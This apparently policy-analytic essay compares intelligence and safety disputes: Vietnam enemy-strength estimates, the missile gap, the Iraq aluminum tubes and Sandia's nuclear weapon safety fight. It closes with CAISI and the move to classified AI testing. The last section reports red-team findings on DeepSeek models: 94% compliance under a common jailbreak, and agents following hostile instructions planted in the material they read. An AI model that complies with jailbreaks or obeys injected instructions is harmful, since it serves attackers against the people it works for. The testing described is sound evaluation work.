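A week after the estimate appeared, Westmoreland told the press that the enemy was certainly losing. The Tet offensive began on January 30, 1968, and in its first two days communist forces attacked Saigon and 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals. They suffered crippling losses and the population did not rise in their support, but the scale of the attack discredited the claim that they were close to exhaustion.

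Tet also exposed an inconsistency in MACV's figures. The command estimated that about 77,000 attackers had taken part and that 38,600 had died in the offensive and its aftermath. A CIA officer applied a ratio of three wounded for every two killed, which gave about 58,000 wounded and 96,500 casualties in all, more than the entire attacking force. MACV had either exaggerated the enemy's losses or undercounted its troops.

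CIA analysts soon found evidence that irregulars had fought in the offensive, and the agency abandoned the compromise, but the military did not. In May 1968 Helms reported to the White House that the two sides could not agree and that the military still refused to estimate the number of irregulars. The CIA's estimate was 90,000 to 140,000.

Nobody knows the true enemy total. Carver continued to defend his bargain, arguing that a much stronger enemy would have followed up its first attacks. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts in 1967, called the evidence for the higher figure "spongy". The low and high ends of the CIA's own 1968 range were 150,000 apart, so thin evidence explains a good part of the disagreement.

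### Interest and error in 1967

George Allen, Carver's deputy, recalled that Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's enemy-strength section, told him in July 1967 that he privately shared the CIA's figure of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000. Hawkins and his former chief, General Joseph McChristian, later testified in the libel case between Westmoreland and CBS that officers had known the true number was almost certainly much higher. Thin evidence or an honest mistake can't explain a ceiling that officers believed was too low. Together with the change of method and the military's refusal to revise its position after Tet, these accounts make organizational interest the best explanation for the low count.

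It is less clear whose interest it was. In April 1967 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had asked the CIA for independent counts of the enemy, an extraordinary request to make of a civilian agency. Some of MACV's own intelligence officers wanted a higher figure. The CIA was divided too. Ford's *Unpopular Pessimism* places the agency's doubts about Vietnam mainly among analysts who wrote finished reports, while some officers in its operational branches enthusiastically shared the White House view. People's particular jobs predicted their positions better than their agencies did.

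The White House also wanted good news, so this may partly be an example of what Krasner described, a leader getting the answer he hoped for. According to Allen, the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, asked the CIA that September to list only favorable developments. Helms sent the list with a cover note protesting that it was not a true picture of the war, and Rostow removed the note before passing the list to Johnson.

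The direction of the bias is also harder to predict from the theory than hindsight suggests. Westmoreland was asking for more troops in 1967, and a higher estimate of enemy strength might have supported his request. But MACV favored a low estimate because it had already promised progress and built its public case on falling enemy numbers.

The failure to foresee Tet looks much more like honest error. A few CIA analysts in Saigon, led by Bob Layton, warned three times in November and December 1967 that a nationwide offensive was coming. Analysts at CIA headquarters rejected the warnings because they expected Hanoi to continue its war of attrition, and on December 15 Carver told Rostow that Layton's assumptions seemed questionable. Headquarters had nothing to gain from a surprise attack. Many CIA analysts who thought MACV's count was too low still misread what the enemy meant to do.

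### The missile gap

Military organizations can also prefer high estimates of enemy strength. Between 1958 and 1961, the agencies estimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had or would soon have, and Air Force intelligence repeatedly argued for high figures. A large Soviet missile force helped justify American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would buy and operate. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, argued for low figures. In June 1961, the main text of the joint estimate put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. By September, with better satellite photographs, the agencies had cut this to between 10 and 25, while the Air Force still argued for about 50. The Soviet Union actually had only a handful of launchers.

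Honest error contributed here too. Before reconnaissance satellites, analysts had little evidence apart from test launches and the boasts of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the CIA overestimated the Soviet missile force even though it had no missile budget to defend. But the services' estimates ranked in the order that their budgets would suggest. The Air Force and MACV each argued for the number that suited it, since the Air Force gained from a large threat and MACV from a shrinking one.

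### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy, and they later obtained samples from a shipment stopped on its way there. The tubes were 81 millimeters across. UN rules barred Iraq from owning tubes of this alloy wider than 75 millimeters because they can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the rotor's wall, so an operator can draw off gas richer in the lighter atoms needed for a bomb.

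The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges and that Iraq had therefore restarted its enrichment program. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely the bodies of artillery rockets. The presidential WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reconstructed the dispute in its 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq.

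Energy's specialists accepted that the tubes could work in a centrifuge but thought them a poor choice because the diameter was too small and the walls were too thick. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had built a prototype with carbon-fiber rotors that separated uranium four to five times as well as a machine with these tubes would. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines with these tubes to make material for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

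The tubes fitted the rocket explanation exactly. Iraq already made an 81-millimeter rocket, the Nasser 81, and had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy. The wall thickness also matched. The Department of Energy had published the rocket's dimensions within the government in August 2001.

The CIA had some grounds for believing that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear program before 1991, and American analysts had badly underestimated it. CIA analysts argued that Iraq would build whatever it could without foreign help, even an old design, and they cited two early centrifuge types with thick aluminum walls. The Energy Department replied that one had never worked beyond a pilot plant and that the tubes did not properly match the other. But the buyers had specified very precise manufacturing, which seemed excessive for a rocket. Even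 after the war, the American inspectors of the Iraq Survey Group were puzzled that Iraq had accepted lower-quality, locally made tubes for the same rockets. They concluded that engineers who feared their superiors had tightened the specifications to look effective.

The CIA grew more confident when the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, judged that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 and said they had never received Energy's report. In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA rejected the idea because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

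CIA analysts also treated ordinary facts as suspicious. The estimate cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that Iraq gave the purchase high priority, yet an American manufacturer had quoted Energy $19.27. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called it a cover story, so even evidence for rockets ended up supporting the centrifuge explanation. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes Energy's work as the only consistently good part of the affair. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate committee concluded that the information available at the time pointed to rockets.

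### How Energy joined a conclusion it had undercut

Senators asked for an estimate on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, shortly before Congress voted on war. The agencies circulated a draft on September 23, held a single all-day meeting two days later and approved the text on October 1. The government's expert committee on foreign nuclear programs tried several times to meet about the tubes but never did. The drafters also skipped the usual panel of outside readers. The vice chairman of the council responsible for the estimate told the Senate committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

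According to the estimate, "most agencies" judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) led the majority on the tubes, joined by the NSA and the government's satellite-imagery agency. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded dissents on the tubes, but only State's bureau also dissented from the wider conclusion.

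The CIA, the DIA and Energy all concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, even though they disagreed about the tubes. The CIA and DIA told investigators that they would not have reached this conclusion without the tubes. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but thought the remaining evidence was enough: attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, signs that Iraq was bringing its nuclear scientists back together, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa.

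| Position | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough? | Was Iraq rebuilding its program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| State's intelligence bureau | No | No | No |

Two of the three positions reject the tubes as evidence, and two reject the rest of the evidence, but two accept the conclusion. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma, in which a group can endorse a conclusion even though most of its members reject each argument for it. Readers could not detect this problem from the phrase "most agencies". The phrase also gave every agency the same weight, and a senior CIA official complained to the commission that the FBI's vote on such questions counted as much as Energy's.

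The recorded dissents helped less than they should have. The estimate was 90 pages long, about twice the usual length, which encouraged people to read only the summary. In the rush, the drafters put the State Department's objection to the African uranium story in the section about the tubes. When officials matched the summary to an unclassified paper for the public, they dropped cautious phrases such as "we assess".

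At the drafting meeting, the officer who managed the estimate questioned Energy about why it agreed, and he said that he never fully understood its reasoning. Another former senior intelligence officer told the commission that Energy's position made sense politically but not substantively. Energy's analyst denied that anyone had pressured the department, but conceded that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

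Such inquiries rarely come closer to admitting organizational interest, but the explanation may be incomplete. The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), a technical note of September 13, had already taken both positions before the drafting meeting. The department also had a nonpolitical reason, since a country that secretly looks for uranium probably wants it for a weapon. The African reports rested on forged documents, but the CIA didn't withdraw them until 2003. Energy seems to have sincerely held a weak view and had little desire to examine it.

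### The findings on political pressure

Both inquiries asked whether the administration had pressured the agencies to reach their conclusions. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations. The WMD Commission questioned the analysts who had worked on Iraq's weapons, and all of them denied changing a judgment to suit policymakers. The former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau said the same. His testimony is more credible because his bureau had dissented, so he had no mistake of his own to excuse.

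The commission still described an unhealthy climate. Analysts believed that war was coming, and some sensed that challenges to the consensus would be unwelcome. Managers in the CIA's weapons analysis center rewarded work that fitted the consensus. The center may not have been unusual, however. In an April 2004 survey, 17% of the center's analysts said that some managers made it hard to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical branch.

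These findings have two limits. Investigators relied heavily on asking analysts whether pressure had changed their minds, but biased people can sincerely deny it, as Moore and his colleagues argued about auditors. The commission's mandate also did not cover what policymakers did with the intelligence, and officials could leave the dissents out of their speeches without changing the estimate. On September 8, 2002, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said on CNN that the tubes were "really only suited" to nuclear weapons programs (Institute for Science and International Security, 2003), although Energy had disputed this inside the government for a year. When the Senate committee finished the later part of its inquiry, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, accused the administration of presenting unsubstantiated intelligence as fact, according to FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports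 on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

### Interest and error in 2002

Honest error explains much of the judgment about the tubes. Before 1991 the agencies had missed a real nuclear program, and their analysts were anxious not to miss another. Several foreign services, which had less at stake in Washington's arguments, also thought that Iraq was hiding weapons. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the services had shared reports without always sharing the sources. British intelligence was more careful than the CIA about the tubes and noted that nothing definitely tied them to a nuclear program.

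Self-interest is easier to see in how the CIA defended its position. The agency had told senior officials since 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges, so reversing that judgment would have put its reputation at risk, and it declined to collect the measurements most likely to prove it wrong. But overconfidence could also explain that choice, and the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

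The evidence is stronger for the period after the invasion. A single informant, called Curveball, had supplied most of the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants. One CIA analyst went to Iraq in 2003 and found that Curveball had lied about his job and his whereabouts. When the analyst asked to correct the record, his office director accused him of making waves, and he later had to leave the center. Managers worried about how a reversal would look to the CIA's leaders and the White House. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, but by March 2005 it had not published a new assessment of the biological program or of the tubes.

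The two estimates went wrong in different ways. In 1967 MACV officers defended a number that some of them did not believe. In 2002 most analysts believed what they wrote, and their organizations' interests had more effect on which doubts anyone pursued and how long a mistake went uncorrected.

### The reforms after 2004

The first changes concerned sources. The Iraq estimate's drafters had not realized how much its judgment on biological weapons depended on Curveball, or that another source was a known fabricator. New rules require the agency that collected a report to check its source's reliability before an estimate uses the report. The WMD Commission found in 2005 that newer estimates already described gaps, weak sources and disagreements more openly.

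Congress went further in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which created a director of national intelligence separate from the head of the CIA. As a result, the person in charge of joint estimates no longer runs one of the agencies that argue over them. The act also required the new director to make someone responsible for alternative analysis, in which analysts build the case for a different explanation, and to have someone check that finished reports are objective.

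In 2007 the director turned these aims into written standards for all the agencies, in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. They must also explain when and why a judgment has changed, which addresses the reluctance that followed the Iraq war. A 2015 revision gave numerical ranges to words of likelihood, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how solid the evidence is, so an analyst can judge something very likely but have low confidence in that judgment.

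The November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program shows the difference this can make. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003. But Energy and the council that manages the estimates had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire program, and the published summary stated this next to the main judgment. Readers of the 2002 estimate would have had to infer Energy's reservations from a dissent about tubes.

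The reforms do less to address organizational self-interest. The former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau told the commission that intelligence chiefs must stay close to the president to be useful, and that this closeness threatens their objectivity. Helms faced that problem in 1967, and rules about sourcing don't remove it. Dissenting footnotes must also still come from agencies. Two Army analysts complained after the Iraq war that the estimate had left out their lower figure for Iraq's chemical weapons. The commission found that nobody had suppressed the figure, and that the Army center could dissent only through the DIA, which had accepted the majority's text. A dissent in a secret document also helps only the people who are allowed to read it, and the same limit applies to classified tests of AI models.

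## Nuclear weapon safety: the weapons laboratories and the armed services

American nuclear weapons are the earlier case closest to the present arrangement for AI. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designed the electrical systems that arm and fire them. A civilian agency (the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975, the Department of Energy from 1977) oversaw the three laboratories and shared responsibility for safety with the Defense Department. The armed services set the military requirements and kept the weapons. In 1974 Sandia told the government that the bombs then on alert could not be relied on to stay safe in a fire or a crash. The most worrying of them stayed on alert until 1990.

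### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. These two requirements conflict. Every extra safety switch is one more part that can fail in a war, and safer explosives are heavier, which reduces range or yield.

The services put more weight on "always", the requirement that weapons work whenever they are ordered to be used. A 1984 Pentagon directive called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which put the requirements first. The services cared about safety, since their own crews would have been the first to die in an accident. But a commander has to show readiness every day, and a rare accident will probably not happen during any one commander's tour.

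For a long time, the laboratories also tended to put delivery and reliability ahead of safety. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that Sandia treated delivery dates to the military as absolute. In the 1960s Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer, pointed out in a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more staff worked on reliability than on safety. Managers withdrew the memo and kept a single copy on file. Stevens thought it was unfair to Sandia and worried that the laboratory's rivals would use it.

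Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) how a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, and a single low-voltage switch kept it from exploding.

### The Walske criteria

According to Schlosser, a 1955 Army study of past natural disasters in the United States proposed tolerating accidental nuclear explosions about as often as equally destructive floods and earthquakes. A 1957 Sandia report, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as building on the Army's work, argued that existing safety figures covered only random component failures and left out human error, the larger danger.

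By the mid-1960s a typical specification allowed a one-in-a-million chance of premature detonation, but didn't say whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's link to the Atomic Energy Commission, saw a political problem, because if the figure applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 carried a risk of about 1 in 100. Sandia's engineers told him they had meant one in a million per accident. Walske kept that figure for accidents and set a stricter limit of one in a billion per weapon for everyday conditions. For 10,000 weapons, that makes a combined risk of 1 in 100,000, which Stevens calls "probably an acceptable level of risk". Walske and the engineers thus derived the limit for each weapon from a total risk that officials could defend.

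| Situation | Limit set in 1968 |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operations | 1 in 1 billion per weapon over its lifetime |
| Accident, such as a fire or crash | 1 in 1 million per accident |
| Between launch and the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conventional explosive set off at one point | 1 in 1 million chance of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

Walske told the Commission that the new limits on premature detonation should not make weapons slower or costlier to develop. The limits applied only to future weapons, so thousands of older ones were left unchanged. There was also no limit for accidents that scatter plutonium without a nuclear explosion, and there was still none in 1990, although such accidents had happened at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in January 1968.

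Engineers cannot verify by trial that a weapon has at most a one-in-a-million chance of detonating in an accident. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to put about three million weapons through accidents without a detonation. Sandia therefore divided the claim into parts that it could test.

Its design, finished in 1972, seals the critical electrical parts inside a barrier. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One lets power through only after a coded signal from the crew, and the other only after motion that matches a real flight. A third part, the weak link, is a component the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor, and is built to fail at a lower temperature than the strong links. In a fire, the weak link should therefore fail first, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

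Tests and analysis supported a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for one strong link. If two links fail independently, the chance of both failing is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But if a crash violent enough to defeat the first link has a 10% chance of defeating the second, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, accepted the reasoning for the links but warned that nobody could confirm such figures for every possible accident.

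### What Sandia found, and what its managers did about it

Sandia set up a department for weapon design safety in 1968, with Stevens in charge. Its engineers studied what accidents did to the older bombs. In a fire, plastic insulation could char and begin to conduct electricity, and solder could melt, so current could bypass a safety switch. The switch was also too easy to move because it operated on ordinary direct current, which is plentiful in a damaged aircraft's wiring.

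Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft needed urgent work. His superior, Glenn Fowler, agreed, and in February 1974 they had the case presented to Sandia's top managers. The first resistance came from within Sandia, where two vice presidents opposed the work. They argued that a retrofit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that newer weapons would replace the old ones, and that the money should go to more challenging research.

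Fowler went ahead and wrote to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Commission's military division, on November 15, 1974. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints the letter. Fowler explained that designers had expected these weapons to be kept mostly in storage bunkers, but the services had kept many of them on alert since the early 1960s. He proposed to retire or refit seven types and replace four over the next decade. Stevens adds that Sandia wanted the secretary of defense to be told of the risk, and wanted alert duty limited in the meantime to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

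Graves and Don Cotter, who had by then succeeded Walske at the Pentagon, visited Sandia and saw an exhibit of burned and crushed weapon parts that became known as the Burned-Board Briefing. According to Stevens, both men were furious. Cotter had worked at Sandia and had recalled an earlier version of Brumleve's complaint there in 1965.

### Sixteen years of studies

Stevens, who spent three decades at Sandia and is hardly neutral, describes the official response as mostly delaying actions in the form of further studies. Even by his account, though, the first study was good. In 1975 and 1976, technical groups from the services and the laboratories rated the whole stockpile by a single method and agreed on a definition of modern safety standards. If the dispute was about facts, it should have narrowed at this point, by the test that Bendor and Hammond suggest. But the Pentagon did not respond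 to the resulting modernization plan until March 1979, and its response was mixed.

| Weapon | What Fowler proposed in 1974 | What the Pentagon decided in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| B28FI strategic bomb | Replace | Refit from fiscal 1981 |
| Older B61 bombs | Retire or refit | Rebuild from fiscal 1983 |
| B53 strategic bomb | Retire or refit | Refit from fiscal 1983, if cost and feasibility allow |
| B57 tactical bomb | Replace | No refit; B61s to take over its alert duty |
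| SRAM, a short-range missile carried by bombers | Retire or refit | Wait for further studies |

The dates then slipped. In a letter from about 1981, Sandia blamed production funding for a year's delay to the B28 kits and expected the first shipment in April 1983. Sandia also reported that a disagreement with the Army had held up another warhead, and that other work was straining its own development staff. The Pentagon formally accepted the B61-7, a rebuilt older bomb with the new safety system, on November 15, 1985, eleven years to the day after Fowler's letter. A presidential task group that year called it "distressing" that modifications had begun only in 1984, although the technical means had existed since 1973.

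Lack of capacity explains part of this, because the factory that could rebuild bombs was also building new ones. It can't explain the delay with the SRAM, because taking a missile off alert requires only an order. Schlosser illustrates the risk of waiting with a fire in September 1980, when a B-52 loaded with SRAMs and B28s burned for hours on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while a strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons.

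Some of the arguments were about how to measure risk. In 1974 an Air Force colonel proposed loading more plutonium-bearing weapons onto each transport aircraft, which would save about $18 million a year. He argued that fewer flights meant fewer crashes, and the laboratories replied that each crash would be worse. Both were right. Doubling the load halves the expected number of crashes but doubles the number of weapons in each, so the expected number of weapons in crashes stays the same. The choice depends on whether one worries more about the frequency of accidents or their severity, and each side had chosen the measure that supported its policy.

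### The case for the services

The services had legitimate reasons to resist. Deterrence required armed bombers that could take off within minutes. Money spent on old bombs could also delay new ones that would have modern safety features from the start. In its 1979 letter, the Pentagon put new weapons first for safety spending, which is sensible if the replacements arrive on time. The SRAM's replacements did not, and one of them was later canceled.

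The Navy's Trident II missile shows the trade-off between safety and performance most clearly. Insensitive high explosive is very hard to set off by accident, but it has only about two-thirds the energy of conventional high explosive by weight. Using it would have meant carrying seven warheads per missile instead of eight, lowering their yields, or giving up about 10% of the missile's range. In 1983 the Navy chose the conventional explosive, judging that the insensitive kind would add little safety because crews handled the missiles in isolated places. The Drell panel wasn't sure this decision was wrong, but it wanted better data and a fresh look at whether the country still needed the full range and load.

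Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, which also seemed to favor the services. But a clean record is weak evidence that the risk of a rare event is low. Even if the true risk between 1974 and 1990 had been as high as 1% a year, the chance of no detonation in those sixteen years would have been about 85%.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, explained in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) why organizations misread such records. He compared the optimistic theory that organizations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they put safety first, add backups and learn from mistakes with Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly linked systems will eventually fail. Sagan added organizational politics to Perrow's account. Units within an organization protect their autonomy and reputation, so they have reason to hide errors,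 blame individuals, or treat a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. He expected the military's nuclear command to fit the optimistic theory if any organization did, but he found a long series of close calls.

One of his examples is the bomber that crashed near Thule. The Air Force kept an armed B-52 circling there to watch over an early-warning radar, so that if contact with the radar failed, commanders could tell a fault from a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would in an attack. The backup had created a new way to start a war by mistake, and the people who reviewed the flights' safety had not considered it.

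### What the laboratories stood to gain

Safety work also served the laboratories' interests. Stevens admits that most Sandia staff saw weapon development as a lifetime career with steady funding, and he remembers starting the safety department on the understanding that it would produce a breakthrough or be disbanded. The department therefore had reason to find fault with the old designs. The laboratories also wanted to keep testing nuclear explosives, and safer warheads gave them an argument against a test ban. The Drell panel, whose three members included a former director of Livermore, called for more laboratory research into safer designs.

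Safety arguments could also decide who got a contract. In 1975 Sandia competed with an Army arsenal to build the arming systems for the Pershing II missile. An Army board chose Sandia, but a higher authority reversed half of the decision, citing nuclear safety. Stevens, whose side lost, thought the argument was flimsy. He also accuses the arsenal of trying to rewrite the Army's safety guide so that its own parts would get all the credit.

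None of this makes Sandia's findings wrong. Anyone could inspect the burned parts, and in 1974 Sandia's managers had thought it was in their interest to keep quiet.

### How the deadlock broke

Neither more information nor recorded dissent ended the deadlock. By 1990 Sandia had given its briefing to about 5,000 people, including senior officers and the heads of military departments. The Energy Department's member of the joint safety group had filed a minority opinion that the Short-Range Attack Missile (SRAM) failed the standards, but the missile stayed on alert.

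Sandia had trouble getting senior officials to act on its concerns about weapon safety. In 1988 Peurifoy invited the senior officials responsible for nuclear weapons to a briefing and got no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the under secretary of energy, who agreed that it was serious and passed it down to the acting assistant secretary. In early 1989 Welber signed another letter, but to preserve good relations he softened the wording and sent it to the acting assistant secretary. He got no answer. That March, Sandia asked its lawyers whether it had warned the government properly, and they concluded that it had.

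On April 26, 1989, Senator John Glenn visited New Mexico to help a colleague's campaign and spent half a day at Sandia. After hearing Peurifoy, he asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Glenn was about to see Watkins and offered to raise it. By July both Watkins and the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, had been briefed. The Pentagon's top nuclear official still wrote terms for a new SRAM study that demanded specific probabilities, which nobody could observe. Newspapers reported the story in the spring of 1990, and on June 8 Cheney took the SRAM off alert.

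For years, organizational interest led officials below the secretaries to keep the question from them. Krasner would see the eventual decision as a leader's choice, and he would have a point, because it came quickly once a secretary had to take responsibility for it. The Cold War was also ending, so the missile's absence mattered less than it would have in 1980.

The Drell panel reported in December that only 52% of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system and only 25% had the insensitive explosive. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than anyone had believed. The panel objected that the services chaired the groups that reviewed their own weapons, and that officers who pressed safety concerns could be risking their careers. It proposed independent "red teams" to look for flaws in each design, and an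 advisory committee with direct access to both secretaries. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a weapon's sponsors would have to show that it was safe.

Most of the improvement came from retiring weapons. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in September 1991, and by the mid-1990s the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged that retirements had helped to resolve most of the panel's concerns. The group campaigns against nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to overstate the stockpile's safety. Trident II, however, kept its conventional explosive.

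### Where the comparison with AI fails

Sandia had one customer and a steady budget, and it did not lose a market when a weapon was late, so its engineers could press a warning for sixteen years with little harm to the laboratory. An AI developer that did the same would be arguing against its own financial interest. The Energy Department, the civilian agency, was also much stronger than CAISI, its AI counterpart. It owned the laboratories and their designs, while CAISI sees only what developers agree to show it.

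The evidence also differs. Everyone agreed on what a nuclear explosion was, and generals and engineers could both see that a circuit board was charred, but an AI model's measured ability can change with the computing power that testers allow it. A weapon also stays the same for decades and can be recalled from its bunker, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

The failure calculation for strong links is the part of nuclear weapon safety that applies least well to AI. Two strong links that each fail in one accident in a thousand can have a joint failure rate of one in a million, because an accidental fire isn't aimed at their weaknesses. But people who attack an AI model will keep searching for a single jailbreak that gets past both safeguards.

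## CAISI and the shift to classified testing of AI models in the United States

In November 2024 the NSA joined a federal taskforce on AI testing that a small civilian office chaired. Since June 2026 the NSA's director has had the authority to decide which AI models are powerful enough for special government review, and the civilian office, CAISI, has stopped publishing its findings. In between, officials in several parts of the government competed for control. Some of that contest is on the record, but much of what is known about it comes from reporters' anonymous sources.

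### A civilian testing center

The Commerce Department set up the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The department put it inside NIST, an agency that develops measurement standards and has no power to regulate AI companies, so the center had to persuade developers to cooperate. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. That autumn the center and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes published their findings, although the agreements did not require them to.

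The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce followed in November. NIST's staff know how to measure things, but they can't judge on their own whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon reveals anything dangerous, because the relevant information is classified. The Energy Department's laboratories have that information, and the NSA has the equivalent for cryptography and cyberattacks. The taskforce let the center borrow their experts while keeping the lead and its own ties to the companies.

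President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025 but kept the center. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, as quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Lutnick added that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in AI, which left one small office responsible for both finding faults in American models and helping them succeed.

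### The DeepSeek evaluation

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and it solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. One of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

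DeepSeek did much worse on security. When testers used a common jailbreak, its R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow hostile instructions that testers had planted in the material they read. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

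A company choosing a model can use these figures regardless of its view of China. But the evaluation also served American trade policy. Lutnick, whose department promotes American exports, presented it as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, later valued it for similar reasons, crediting CAISI in a June 2026 letter with helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

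The figures may still be right, and other testers can check them because DeepSeek's weights are public. The weakness is CAISI's selective publication. Its public reports included American models only as a comparison for Chinese ones, although CAISI was also testing unreleased American models. If it found a serious flaw in one of those, readers of the reports would not know.

CAISI's reliance on voluntary access to American models could have produced the same list of publications even without the influence of trade policy. CAISI could download DeepSeek's models without permission, and it had no confidentiality agreement with the company. If it published an unwelcome report on an American model, it could lose access to the developer's next one.

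### Who decides under Executive Order 14409

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five American developers and had become the federal government's main tester of AI models. The executive order that Trump signed on June 2 does not mention CAISI. The order was partly a response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

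| Decision | Who leads or decides | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the secret cyber benchmark and of the voluntary framework | Treasury; the Pentagon, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency | The White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
| Whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | The national cyber director; the science adviser; the cybersecurity agency; others from the Pentagon |
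| Which "trusted partners" get a covered model early | Developers and the government together | Not specified |

Commerce, CAISI's parent department, is consulted only on the design, and the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it about a particular model. The order doesn't stop CAISI from testing, but it gives another agency the decision that matters most for a developer.

The agencies in charge were not obviously better prepared. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the administration, noted that the Homeland Security agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. It thought the Treasury understood threats to banks but lacked the expertise to lead on AI risk in general. The Congressional Research Service said the order relied on existing funds and left unclear who would do the technical work of building a benchmark.

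The NSA has the expertise to test the models, but it also wants to use them. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Mitchell relays an Axios report that the NSA was already using a preview of Mythos in April. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA's deputy director, who wanted access to "all" models, did not say which companies were taking part in the new program. An agency that plans to use a model has good reason to test it early and thoroughly, but less reason to share the results.

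The timing of the review makes this more important. If the model finds new flaws in widely used software, the NSA could know about them for up to a month before trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get access to the model. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to get such flaws repaired. It opened in July as GOLD EAGLE, but the government has not published the terms on which companies take part.

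### The cut from 90 days to 30

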